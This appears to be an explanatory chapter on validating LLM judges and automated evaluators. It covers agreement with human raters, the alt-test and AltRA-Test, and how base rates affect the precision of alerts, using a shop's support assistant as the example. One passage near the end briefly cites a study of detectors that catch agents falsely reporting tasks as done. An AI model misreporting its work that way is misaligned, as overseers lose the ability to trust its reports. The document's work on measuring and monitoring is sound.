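Newer judges did better on clearer criteria. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 pairs of one criterion and one output, which is either a research report or a record of a coding agent at work. Two groups of people labelled every pair independently and agreed on 90.4% of them (kappa 0.808), and the researchers then settled the disagreements. Of 18 judge models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was best on research reports, with a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 was best on coding, with 89.4%. The two human groups averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against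 the final labels. Balanced accuracy matters for coding because 83% of the labels there are "satisfied", so a judge that always gave that label would be right 83% of the time.

The human average for coding combines two very different scores. The hired annotators scored 94.8% and the internal group 86.2%, and GPT-5.4 scored between them. The comparison somewhat favours people, because any verdict that both groups shared became the final label. However, Peng and colleagues had removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, and a live product has no such filter. Coding records average 49,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), and checking four or five criteria in one call lowered every tested model's score on these records, often by more than ten points. Teams that combine criteria to save money should also combine them when measuring agreement.

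Results for graded scores are much weaker. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three fast, cheaper language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and two *decision models*, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, on the same 5,003 pairs of outputs and criteria from nine sets of human judgments. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. On the two sets with yes-or-no criteria, which covered chemistry answers and health advice, accuracy ranged from 70% to 81%. On the seven graded sets, the judges gave the same grade as the human raters between 13% and 72% of the time.

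The decision models were usually a reasonable substitute for the language models, which cost at least 16 times as much. Each decision model was significantly less accurate than a language model in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. But on one set of graded chatbot replies, always giving the same grade would have been right 60% of the time, and only one version of the Decider did better than that.

Rao and Callison-Burch also found that the judges (Jev and the three language models) agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven graded sets. For learner essays, the average weighted kappa was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and labels. When Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, about twice the rate expected if errors were independent. The more expensive models from the same three vendors made largely the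 same mistakes.

A single agreement figure can also hide large differences between criteria. *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a small assistant at MacEwan University that answers students' questions about postponing exams. Three people and GPT-5.4 scored its answers to 43 test questions from 0 to 2 on groundedness (whether the policy documents supported the answer) and correctness. Weighted kappa between GPT-5.4 and the people was 0.400 for groundedness but 0.144 for correctness, where GPT-5.4 graded more generously than the people and matched their grade on 18 of the 43 answers.

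The researchers then ran the same underlying model at full precision on a different service, with GPT-5.4 and the rubric unchanged. The answers improved, and kappa for correctness rose to 0.463. Kappa for groundedness fell to 0.389, even though exact matches rose from 28 to 29 out of 39. The paper describes the earlier 0.400 as "moderate" agreement and 0.389 as "fair". All four figures are rough because there were so few answers, and several things changed between the two runs. Still, GPT-5.4 agreed least with people on the cheaper version, which the team had deployed.

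Differences like these are common. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which covers replies to users showing signs of psychosis, reports an overall kappa with the human consensus of 0.75 for a Gemini model, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. Kappa on the seven individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. The shop should therefore measure agreement on "states the refund period" and "explains how to start a return" separately, especially if only one of them can trigger an alert.

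### Is human agreement a ceiling?

If the shop's own staff agree on only 80% of answers, it seems unreasonable to ask more of the evaluator. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) was that agreement between annotators is roughly the upper limit for an automated classifier. Where people's labels depend on mood or personal taste, an evaluator has no consistent pattern to learn. Some recent results fit this view. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five judge models, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, reached 88% of the human level of agreement on the quality of answers to cultural questions, but only 58% and 66% on two more subjective rubrics.

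But an evaluator can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other. Suppose every answer has a right verdict, and each rater finds it 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. Two raters will agree on 68% of answers: 64% where both are right and 4% where both are wrong. A perfect evaluator would agree with any one rater 80% of the time, and with the majority of three about 90% of the time. Richie, Grover and Tsui used simulations to argue the same point in a 2022 paper with the phrase "is not the ceiling" in its title.

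This argument also makes it easy to overrate an evaluator. For example, an evaluator that is right only 75% of the time, which is worse than every member of staff, will agree with the majority of three staff on 70% of answers. That looks better than the 68% agreement between two members of staff, but the comparison is unfair because a majority vote cancels some individual mistakes. A fourth member of staff would agree with the same majority on 74% of answers.

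*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in published results on software tasks. It reanalysed three datasets with three to nine human ratings per item, and compared each rater with the median of the others to give human raters the same advantage as the judge. By this measure, the best judge from each original study (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4 and Mistral Large) scored below the human raters overall.

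GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo seemed to beat people on the items that people disputed most, but part of that advantage came from how the items were chosen. If a researcher selects items because certain raters disagreed on them, those raters are bound to agree poorly there, and anyone whose ratings weren't used in the selection looks better by comparison. He et al. tested this by putting a human rater in the judge's place, and on disputed code summaries the human showed the same apparent advantage as GPT-4-turbo. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 showed no consistent gain over the older judges, so a newer model doesn't guarantee better agreement on subjective criteria.

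These results weaken the claim in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) that well-prompted judges match or exceed human agreement in subjective domains. Its leading example is a 2023 study in which GPT-4 agreed with the human consensus more often than individual people did. This comparison can be fair only if each person is compared with a consensus that excludes their own vote. Formal tests of whether an evaluator can replace a rater use the same principle.

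An evaluator can score higher on agreement than human raters without reading the answers. One of the datasets used by Rao and Callison-Burch contains long answers to everyday questions. Human raters matched the rounded average of their colleagues' ratings 55% of the time. A rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched the labels 68% of the time, about as often as the judge models did.

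The shop's evaluator only has to match the head of customer service, even if other staff would disagree, so the more relevant limit may be how consistent that person is. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) reports that models trained on brain recordings labelled by a single team agreed with that team's labels more than specialists usually agree with each other, apparently because the models had learned the team's way of judging. In the Twitter study, annotators agreed with their own earlier labels more than with other people's in nearly every dataset.

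Closer agreement with human raters does not always make an evaluator better. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people worked with a language model after reading a description of it that was accurate, flattering or unflattering. The description affected how intelligent and useful they found the model, and the difference narrowed but did not disappear after three tasks. An evaluator that reproduced these ratings perfectly would also reproduce the description's effect on them.

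### Outputs with more than one defensible verdict

The arithmetic above assumed that every answer has a right verdict, but some don't. One careful person might pass the answer that says "a month" instead of "30 days", another might fail it, and a third might find both verdicts reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this *rating indeterminacy*. It differs from carelessness because a rater who reread the answer would still find both verdicts acceptable.

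Most labelling tasks make people pick one verdict even when they find more than one reasonable, which Guerdan and colleagues call *forced choice*. The alternative is a *response set*, in which people mark every verdict they consider reasonable. A forced "pass" can come from someone who would accept only "pass" or from someone who would also have accepted "fail", and no later calculation can tell the two apart, even if nobody makes a mistake.

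This loss can lead a team to choose the wrong evaluator. Suppose that of 100 answers, 60 are plainly fine, 20 are plainly wrong and 20 could go either way. When the shop's staff have to choose, they pass all 20 doubtful answers. One evaluator judges every plain case correctly but fails the doubtful answers, so it agrees with staff on 80. Another passes the doubtful answers but also passes 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so it agrees on 90. The second evaluator scores higher on these labels even though it misses half of the wrong answers, while the first never gives a verdict that staff would call unreasonable. With response sets, which accept either verdict on a doubtful answer, the first scores 100 and the second 90.

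Forced-choice agreement can mislead when people and models settle doubtful cases in opposite ways. Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks and found that, in the worst case, the judge chosen by forced-choice agreement performed 31% worse than the judge chosen with response sets.

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, used online comments that people had rated for toxicity by forced choice. It therefore had to assume how often a rater who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic", and the results depended heavily on that assumption. When the assumed share was 20% or less, the usual method picked the right judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At 30%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the human decisions on 55% of comments, while the best available judge matched 84%. One of the response-set measures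 also led to serious mistakes when the assumed share was low. The case for response sets is therefore strongest when a team collects them instead of guessing.

Rounding graded scores to a single label causes a similar problem. In the learner essays that Rao and Callison-Burch used, 47% of the average ratings fell exactly halfway between two grades. The Decider seemed to mark essays almost half a grade too low when halves were rounded up, but showed almost no bias when they were rounded down.

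Disputed outputs can also be common. In one of He and colleagues' datasets, six people rated how well 400 notes on code changes described the change. All six gave the same score to only 8.5% of the notes, and for about half of them the scores differed by two or more points on a five-point scale. Non-literal language can also lead an evaluator to disagree with human raters. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with trained raters on interpretations of interviews with teachers. The model's faithfulness and correctness scores differed from the human ratings mainly where the interpretation was nuanced or not literal.

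The remedy that takes the least extra rating work is to give raters a third option, such as "maybe", and tell them to use it whenever both verdicts are reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues recommend this in the earlier version of their paper. In their simulations, one rating per output with that option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it. The shop could then report the evaluator's recall and specificity on the clear cases, and separately how often it flags the doubtful ones.

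The shop still has to decide whether a flag on a doubtful answer should open a ticket only when most of its staff would accept "fail" as a reasonable verdict, or even when only a few would. For an answer that says "a month", the choice depends on whether a support agent's time costs more than an occasional parcel that arrives a day late.

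## Testing whether an evaluator can stand in for a human rater

After measuring agreement, the shop still has to decide whether to rely on the evaluator. On the 1,000 answers in the first example, the evaluator caught 80 of 100 failures and wrongly flagged 45 good answers, for a kappa of 0.675. The head of customer service wants to know whether the evaluator can do the reading that staff do now, but can't tell from that kappa. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) raise the same problem in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* when they ask, "is an F1 score of 0.6 sufficient?" There is no general standard for answering that question.

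Staff also disagree with one another, so the shop can't tell whether 0.675 is poor or about what a careful person would get. The figure depends partly on which answers were in the sample. To decide whether the evaluator can stand in for a human rater, the shop needs to set a pass mark before seeing the result and allow for chance variation in the sample.

### Acceptance rules in essay scoring

Testing companies faced this decision long before language models, because they wanted software to mark essays and short written answers. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, proposed guidelines for high-stakes tests in which software marks alongside people. Three of their thresholds came into wide use:

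- Quadratic weighted kappa between the software and a human marker should be at least 0.70.
- That kappa should be no more than 0.10 below the kappa between two human markers.
- The software's average score should differ from the human average by no more than 0.15 standard deviations.

Liu, Brew and colleagues (2014), in *Automated Scoring of Constructed-Response Science Items*, illustrate the rule about loss with two people who agree at 0.80 and software that agrees with them at 0.60. The loss is 0.20, twice the 0.10 that the rule allows. The usual defence of the 0.70 threshold is that a correlation of 0.70 means the software accounts for about half of the variation in scores (0.70² = 0.49). Liu and colleagues called the choice of kappa thresholds "rather arbitrary" and used the more lenient Landis and Koch labels for their own low-stakes science questions. Besides agreement, Williamson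 and colleagues wanted evidence that the software suited the purpose of the test, that its scores fitted with independent measures, that it worked across different tasks, and that its effects on groups of test takers were acceptable.

The shop's evaluator narrowly fails these rules because its kappa of 0.675 is below 0.70. Kappa depends on the base rate, so the same evaluator would have passed, with a kappa of 0.75, if 20% of the answers had been failures instead of 10%. The base rate has less effect on the rule about loss, because the human markers' kappa also changes with the base rate.

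Errors by the human markers cause a further problem. A low kappa can come from poor software or from inconsistent people, as Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, point out. They work at ETS, a large American testing organisation, whose researchers have proposed a different measure, PRMSE. It compares the software with a response's *true score*, the average that the response would get from a great many human markers:

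PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error against the true score) / (variance of the true scores)

A PRMSE of 1 means perfect prediction of true scores, and 0 means the software does no better than giving everyone the average score. True scores can't be observed, but a sample of responses with two human ratings is enough to estimate the quantities in the formula. Weighted kappa and PRMSE can conflict badly. On one test question, the weighted kappa was 0.86 and the difference in means was 0.01, both comfortably acceptable, but PRMSE was only 0.25.

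To find out what PRMSE is good enough, Casabianca and colleagues took the scores of 11,532 pupils on an English test, made the software's scores on one writing question worse in controlled ways, and recalculated the results. They suggest the minimum could be anywhere from 0.70 to about 0.95, depending on the stakes and how much of the total score comes from software. In one run, random noise lowered the question's PRMSE to 0.70 and its kappa to 0.74, still above the old threshold. On a shortened test, this raised the share of pupils placed at a different level than under human marking from 1.2% to 3.3%. Worse scores on a single question caused that increase, so whether a kappa of 0.74 is acceptable depends on how the school uses the levels.

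PRMSE has not replaced the older rules. Casabianca and colleagues say large testing programmes still base their practice heavily on the 2012 framework, and the Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* lists exact agreement and quadratic weighted kappa among its metrics.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon and colleagues also compare the model with people, but they use a statistical test instead of a fixed agreement threshold. Their *Alternative Annotator Test*, or alt-test, checks whether a model represents a group of raters about as well as the group's own members do. It needs at least three people to label the same outputs. Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 outputs, and at least 30.

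1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each output, find the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label as the evaluator, and the share who gave the same label as the rater left out. (For graded scores, use the distance from the remaining raters' scores.)
3. Count the outputs on which the evaluator did at least as well as the rater, and those on which the rater did at least as well as the evaluator. Ties count for both. Dividing by the number of outputs gives two proportions, ρᶠ for the evaluator and ρʰ for the rater.
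4. Subtract a cost allowance, ε, from the rater's proportion, because the evaluator is cheaper and faster. The suggested values are 0.2 if the raters are experts, 0.15 if they are trained workers and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.
5. Use a one-sided paired t-test to check whether ρᶠ is significantly greater than ρʰ − ε.
6. Do the same for every other rater, then correct for having run several tests, since each one is another chance of a lucky win. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure does this by setting stricter limits for the p-values. With three raters and a 5% target, the limits are 0.009 for the smallest p-value, 0.018 for the next and 0.027 for the largest.
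7. Calculate the winning rate, ω, which is the share of raters the evaluator beat. It passes if ω is at least 0.5.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla, who all work at the shop, label the same 100 answers pass or fail. All three give the same label on 81 answers, but the evaluator gives the opposite label on 12 of those. On the other 19, one person disagrees with the other two (Ana on 10, Ben on 7 and Carla on 2), and the evaluator's label matches the majority's every time.

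Leaving out Ana means comparing her verdicts and the evaluator's with those of Ben and Carla. On the 12 answers where the evaluator stands alone, Ana matches both colleagues and the evaluator matches neither. On the 10 where Ana stands alone, the evaluator matches both and she matches neither. The other 78 are ties, including those on which Ben and Carla disagree, because any verdict then matches exactly one of them. The evaluator therefore does at least as well as Ana on 88 answers, and Ana does at least as well as the evaluator on 90.

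For the t-test, the difference on each answer is 1 if Ana did better, −1 if the evaluator did better and 0 for a tie. These differences have an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.471. With ε set to 0.15 for trained staff, t = (0.02 − 0.15) / (0.471 / √100) = −2.76, which gives a p-value of 0.003.

| Rater left out | Evaluator at least as good (ρᶠ) | Rater at least as good (ρʰ) | p-value | Limit | Evaluator wins? |
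|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.003 | 0.009 | Yes |
| Ben | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.012 | 0.018 | Yes |
| Carla | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.085 | 0.027 | No |

The winning rate is two out of three, so the evaluator passes. It did worse than all three people, but the allowance made up the difference for Ana and Ben. With an allowance of 0.10, it would not have beaten anyone. The test gives a definite answer, but choosing ε requires much of the judgment that choosing a kappa threshold used to require.

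The choice of ε strongly affects the result. When Calderon and colleagues varied it across ten datasets, nearly every model failed on nearly every dataset below 0.05, and nearly every model passed above 0.3. They accept any value that a researcher can justify, including by the consequences of mistakes. If missing a refund promise costs the shop more than an hour of reading does, the shop has a reason to choose a small ε. It should choose the value before running the test.

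The models in their experiments date from 2024 (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were the strongest), so the results are weak evidence about current ones. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. Results also differed between criteria within a dataset. On photographs of skin lesions, the models passed on criteria about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

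One variant suits a company where the head of customer service has the final say. The head and some other staff label a sample, and the test compares how well the evaluator matches the head's labels with how well each of the other staff does. A team could easily make its evaluator look good by choosing careless people for the comparison. Calderon and colleagues concede that the procedure can't fully prevent this, and ask teams to publish details about their raters and how well they agreed.

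### Mixed panels and AltRA-Test

The alt-test requires the same people to label many of the same outputs. A company whose staff label outputs between other tasks may not meet this requirement even if every output has three labels, because the three people may be different each time.

A related method, the Statistical Turing Test, has the same limitation. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) replaces all of one person's labels with the model's, repeats this for each person, and checks whether the group's Krippendorff's alpha stays about the same. The model tested passed on film ratings (p = 0.004) but not on PolitiFact, a fact-checking dataset (p = 0.155). Because the test looks for similar agreement, a model that made the group agree noticeably more would also fail. That suits a researcher who wants to reproduce the variety in human opinion, but the shop would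 be happy with an evaluator more consistent than its staff.

*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) presents AltRA-Test, which removes the need for shared raters. Eleven of the paper's 20 datasets could not meet the older tests' requirements. Calderon, Reichart and Dror, who designed the alt-test, also co-wrote this paper, so the new test is partly a revision of their earlier one.

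The method uses a *bootstrap*, which imitates the effect of collecting new samples by drawing repeatedly from the one sample available. Each round goes like this:

1. Draw as many outputs as the sample contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each one, draw three of its human labels. These form the all-human panel.
3. Replace one of the three, at random, with the evaluator's label. This gives the mixed panel.
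4. Calculate alpha for both panels. Call them R_h (all human) and R_m (mixed).
5. Calculate R_m − R_h + ε, where ε = 0.1 × (1 − R_h).

Omar and colleagues run 300 rounds. The evaluator passes if the result is above zero in about 95% or more of them.

The margin in step 5 grows with human disagreement. If staff have an alpha of 0.9, the evaluator may lower it by 0.01. If they have an alpha of 0.4, it may lower it by 0.06. In both cases disagreement on the panel may rise by at most a tenth. (For panels larger than three the margin shrinks, because one substitute then makes less difference.)

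When the evaluator replaces one person on a panel of three, two of the panel's three pairs include the evaluator. If it disagrees with people 15% more often than they disagree with each other, disagreement on the panel rises by two thirds of 15%, or 10%. So as long as the evaluator fails about as many answers as people do, the margin lets it disagree with a person up to 15% more often than another person would.

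The evaluator that Ana, Ben and Carla tested fails by this standard. On average, two of them disagree on 12.7 of the 100 answers, so the limit for the evaluator is about 14.6. It disagrees with them on 18.3. If everyone marks about half the answers in this sample as failing, alpha is 0.75 for the staff and 0.67 for the mixed panel. The loss of 0.08 exceeds the margin of 0.025. On the same labels, the evaluator therefore passes one published test, at its recommended setting, and clearly fails the other.

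Omar and colleagues chose the 0.1 in the formula using simulations in which they knew the correct label for every item. With 200 items, AltRA-Test accepted 98% of the simulated models that were more accurate than the simulated people and about 1% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of the more accurate models. It also did better than both older tests. These simulations had four possible labels. With two, as in the shop, the test accepted 82% of the more accurate models at 200 items and fewer at 100, so a shop that labels only 100 answers has a fair chance of rejecting a good evaluator.

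On real data, Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on the 20 datasets, which covered text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, which had the model reason before answering, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). Using each model's best prompt for each dataset raised this to 95 (47%), but some of the extra passes may be luck, because each model had up to five attempts per dataset. A team that tries several prompts should choose one using some of its labelled outputs and run the test on others.

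Whether a model passed depended more on the dataset than on the model. All 11 text models passed at judging how many stars a restaurant review gave, and none passed at rating how persuasive an argument was or how lonely a writer seemed. Human raters agreed closely about loneliness, with an alpha of 0.90, but putting any of the models on the panel lowered alpha to 0.69 or less. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall, passing on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt, while GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of the 17 it could attempt.

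In 49 of the 71 default passes, agreement within the panel was higher with the model included than without it. One dataset, made up of small photographs with known correct labels, also allowed a check on whether the models that pass are accurate. People label these photographs with 94% accuracy. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that passing goes with accuracy, although naming the object in a photograph is much more clear-cut than judging a customer service reply.

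Omar and colleagues conclude that about 100 items often suffice. They took the models that passed with 300 items and found the smallest sample on which each would have passed. The median was 111. This shows how few items the successful models tended to need, but it leaves out models that should have passed but didn't, even with 300 items.

### What a pass leaves open

An evaluator that passes either test is about as good as a typical rater, within the chosen allowance, on outputs like those in the sample. An alert also depends on things that neither test measures.

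The alt-test does not show whether an evaluator catches rare failures. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla all flag the same 5 answers out of 100 and the evaluator flags none. When the test compares the evaluator with each rater, the evaluator matches the other two raters at least as well on 95 answers, and the rater does so on all 100. With an allowance of 0.15, the evaluator still counts as beating all three. The result would be the same if the raters all flagged nine answers and the evaluator missed every one.

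Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass their test by giving almost every item the same score. In one of their datasets, experts gave news summaries the top score for consistency 89% of the time, so a model that always gave that score would have passed. Mistral-v3, a small model, did pass on consistency by giving mostly top scores, though its ratings across the dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'.

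Their remedy is to give more weight to outputs with rare labels. For the shop, the 5 failures together would count as much as the 95 good answers, and the evaluator's proportion would drop from 0.95 to 0.50, far too low to pass. But with half the weight on five answers, the sample gives only as much information as about 19 equally weighted answers, so the shop would need to find and label more failures before it could trust the result.

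AltRA-Test is harder to pass by flagging nothing, because alpha corrects for chance. In the simulations, a model that always gave the most common label passed only when people barely agreed with one another. An evaluator that always misses one kind of serious mistake could still pass, because the margin gives that mistake the same weight as a quibble over "a month". If two members of staff disagree on 12.7 answers in 100, the margin lets the evaluator disagree with them on nearly two more. If one answer in 100 tells a customer to keep using a recalled kettle, the evaluator could miss every such answer, match a typical member of staff on everything else, and pass the test given a large enough sample.

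Passing AltRA-Test also doesn't show that typical raters are good enough. When simulated raters had an alpha below 0.05, a model that answered at random passed in 62% to 92% of runs because it was no worse than they were. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2, which is still low for a decision to interrupt someone's work. People and models can also make the same mistake. If staff and the evaluator both overlook the rule that sale items have a shorter refund period, they will agree on wrong answers, and no test based on human labels can detect the error.

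The typical rater may also not represent the views of some users. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when Omar and colleagues drew panels from all 123 raters. Only one of them passed in all 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three failed among Latinx raters. The failures were narrow, and some could be due to chance because each model took 13 separate tests, but the pooled result did not reveal them.

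A pass applies only to the version of the evaluator that the shop tested. GPT-5.6 Luna passed on 5 of 17 datasets when it reasoned step by step, and on 9 when Omar and colleagues took the majority verdict from three different prompts. If a change in prompting can affect the result that much, the shop should retest the evaluator whenever it changes the prompt or the vendor changes the model.

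## Why rare failures lead to mostly false alarms

An evaluator can be as good as a typical human rater and still send staff mostly false alarms. In the shop's first sample of 1,000 answers, 10% were failures, and 64% of the evaluator's flags were right. Suppose the shop then grows and fixes most of the assistant's faults, so that the assistant sends 100,000 answers a day and only 100 of them (0.1%) are failures. With the same recall of 80% and specificity of 95%, the evaluator would flag 80 failures and 4,995 acceptable answers every day, and its precision would fall from 64% to 1.6%.

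### How the base rate determines precision

Call the base rate b, recall R and specificity S. The evaluator correctly flags a share b × R of all outputs and wrongly flags a share (1 − b) × (1 − S). Precision is the correct flags divided by all the flags:

precision = bR / [bR + (1 − b)(1 − S)]

Suppose the shop improves its evaluator until it catches 90% of failures. With 100 failures and 99,900 acceptable answers a day, precision then depends almost entirely on specificity.

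| Specificity | Real failures flagged | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 99.9% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 99.99% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Better recall helps much less. At 99% specificity, an evaluator that caught every failure would have a precision of 9.1% instead of 8.3%, because the 999 false flags would remain. If failures become ten times rarer, the evaluator has to make about a tenth as many false flags to keep the same precision.

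Judge models can reach 99.9% specificity on some tasks. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports on one that checked answers for required elements. It marked 10.4% of absent elements as present and 0.1% of present elements as absent. If an absent element counts as the failure, the judge's recall is 89.6% and its specificity is 99.9%, almost exactly the values in the middle row of the table. In the shop, slightly more than half of its flags would be false.

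The same arithmetic applies to detecting break-ins on computer networks. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small network with 100,000 logged events a day, two of them break-ins. If a detector caught both and raised a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. With a more realistic recall of 70%, 58% would be real. If it caught both break-ins but raised a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson concluded that such systems are limited by how well they suppress false alarms, and found that several detectors of the time raised between 10 and 1,000 times too many.

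In contrast, almost all of the evaluator's passes are right, largely because failures are rare. At 99% specificity and 90% recall, the shop's evaluator passes 98,911 answers each day, and only 10 of them are failures. This means 99.99% of its passes are right, but 99.9% of all the answers were acceptable to begin with.

### When a flag is worth investigating

Whether 8% or 47% is good enough depends on what a check costs and what it prevents. Suppose a support agent takes six minutes to check a flag, which costs the shop $3, and that catching a wrong answer in time saves the shop $20 on average. The shop pays the $3 for every flag but saves the $20 only when the flag is real. Checking flags is therefore worthwhile if

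precision × loss averted > cost of an investigation

or, in this case, if precision is above 3/20 = 15%. At 99% specificity, the shop would spend $3,267 a day on checks to save $1,800. At 99.9%, it would spend $570 to save the same amount.

The loss averted includes only the harm that the investigation prevents. If half the customers have already mailed their kettles before the agent writes to them, a real flag may save only $10, so the shop needs a precision of 30%.

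Weather forecasters call the cost of acting divided by the loss it prevents the *cost-loss ratio*. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, calculate it for the villagers in Aesop's fable, who stop coming after two or three false alarms. Six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, whenever they run to help the boy, and a wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each. The ratio is 60/600, so they should run whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though up to nine in ten alarms could then be false.

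Staff may also stop responding to alarms. Drawing on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships, Axelsson expected that most operators would lose all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. Only 15% of the shop's alarms are real, which is far too low by that standard.

Roulston and Smith added this loss of trust to their calculation. In their simplest version, people are more likely to respond when the forecaster warns only of likelier events. If acting costs little compared with the loss, the best policy is then to warn only when the event is at least 58% likely. But they assumed how fast trust falls rather than measuring it. They also found that when confident forecasts were rare and people were very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold in this way cut expected costs by less than 5%. For the shop, 15% is a minimum that applies only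 while agents keep checking properly. The shop can monitor this by recording how many tickets agents open and how long they spend on each.

If the judge model also gives a confidence with each verdict, the shop should apply the 15% threshold to its least certain flags, because a set of flags with a good average can still include some that aren't worth checking. When Roulston and Smith's forecaster warns of every event that is at least 58% likely, 79% of the warnings are right on average, because most of those events are more than 58% likely.

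Avoiding a very bad outcome can justify more false alarms. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives an example in which a hazard strikes on one day in 30 and protection costs a tenth of the damage. The warning setting that minimizes average losses raises a false alarm on 8% of harmless days, while the setting that best limits losses in an unusually bad month does so on 23%. The shop can afford many wrong refunds but might not survive a fire caused by a faulty kettle, so it has reason to accept more false alarms about safety.

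### A page at night and a weekly queue

Even if every check would pay for itself, staff have limited time. Suppose the shop's agents can check 100 flags a day and choose them at random. They will find 8 failures a day if the evaluator's specificity is 99%, 47 if it is 99.9% and 90 if it is 99.99%. The evaluator catches 90 failures in each case, but the agents don't get to most of them at 99% specificity, or to almost half of them at 99.9%.

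Some teams flag only as many outputs as they can check. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tested detectors on agents that wrongly report a task as done, and set each detector to flag a tenth of the cases. Half of the small classifier's flags were real failures, while the recall figures imply that only about 9% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's were. When the classifier flagged half as many cases, its recall fell from 72% to 51%.

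Night-time pages need much higher precision than tickets. Suppose waking an engineer costs the shop $300 in overtime and lost work the next day. The page prevents only the harm that would occur before staff see a ticket in the morning. An agent can correct a wrong refund promise at nine o'clock with little extra loss, so that error doesn't justify a page even if the evaluator is never wrong. If the assistant has told a customer that a recalled kettle is safe, acting at night might avert $1,000 more in expected harm than acting in the morning. Paging is then worth the cost if precision is above 30%.

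The number of pages also has to be very small. Google's *Being On-Call* estimates that an incident takes six hours of work on average, including finding the cause and fixing it, so it sets a maximum of two incidents per 12-hour shift. Google's *On-Call* describes a hypothetical team that regularly gets five incidents per shift. The engineers only have time to patch the immediate problems, and some leave for quieter teams.

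Suppose one of 100,000 daily answers gives dangerous advice about a recalled product. An evaluator with 99.9% specificity would send about 100 false pages a day. To send only one, it would need 99.999% specificity, which is what Axelsson required of intrusion detectors. Even then, with 90% recall, slightly more than half its pages would be false. Few teams could show that an evaluator is that specific, so it is usually better for a single flag to open a ticket than to page someone. A company could also wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies of this kind because responding to every signal is too expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

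A weekly review queue can tolerate many more false flags because it interrupts nobody and the analyst is looking for faults in the product rather than trying to help individual customers. If 20 wrong answers come from the same outdated policy page, reading the first is far more useful than reading the other 19. An analyst who reads 200 flags at 8% precision will find about 16 real failures, which is probably enough to reveal the most common faults.

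Rarer faults are easy to miss in such a queue. At 99% specificity, the shop's evaluator raises about 7,600 flags a week. An analyst who reads 200 of them at random has about a 15% chance of seeing even one example of a fault that causes one failure a day. At 99.9% specificity, the evaluator raises about 1,300 flags a week, and the chance rises to 64%.

According to Google's *On-Call*, engineers at Evernote, which makes a note-taking app, page someone only for problems that need immediate action. They send emails about problems that can wait until the next working day and leave the rest on dashboards.

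### How MagicSchool cut its false alarms

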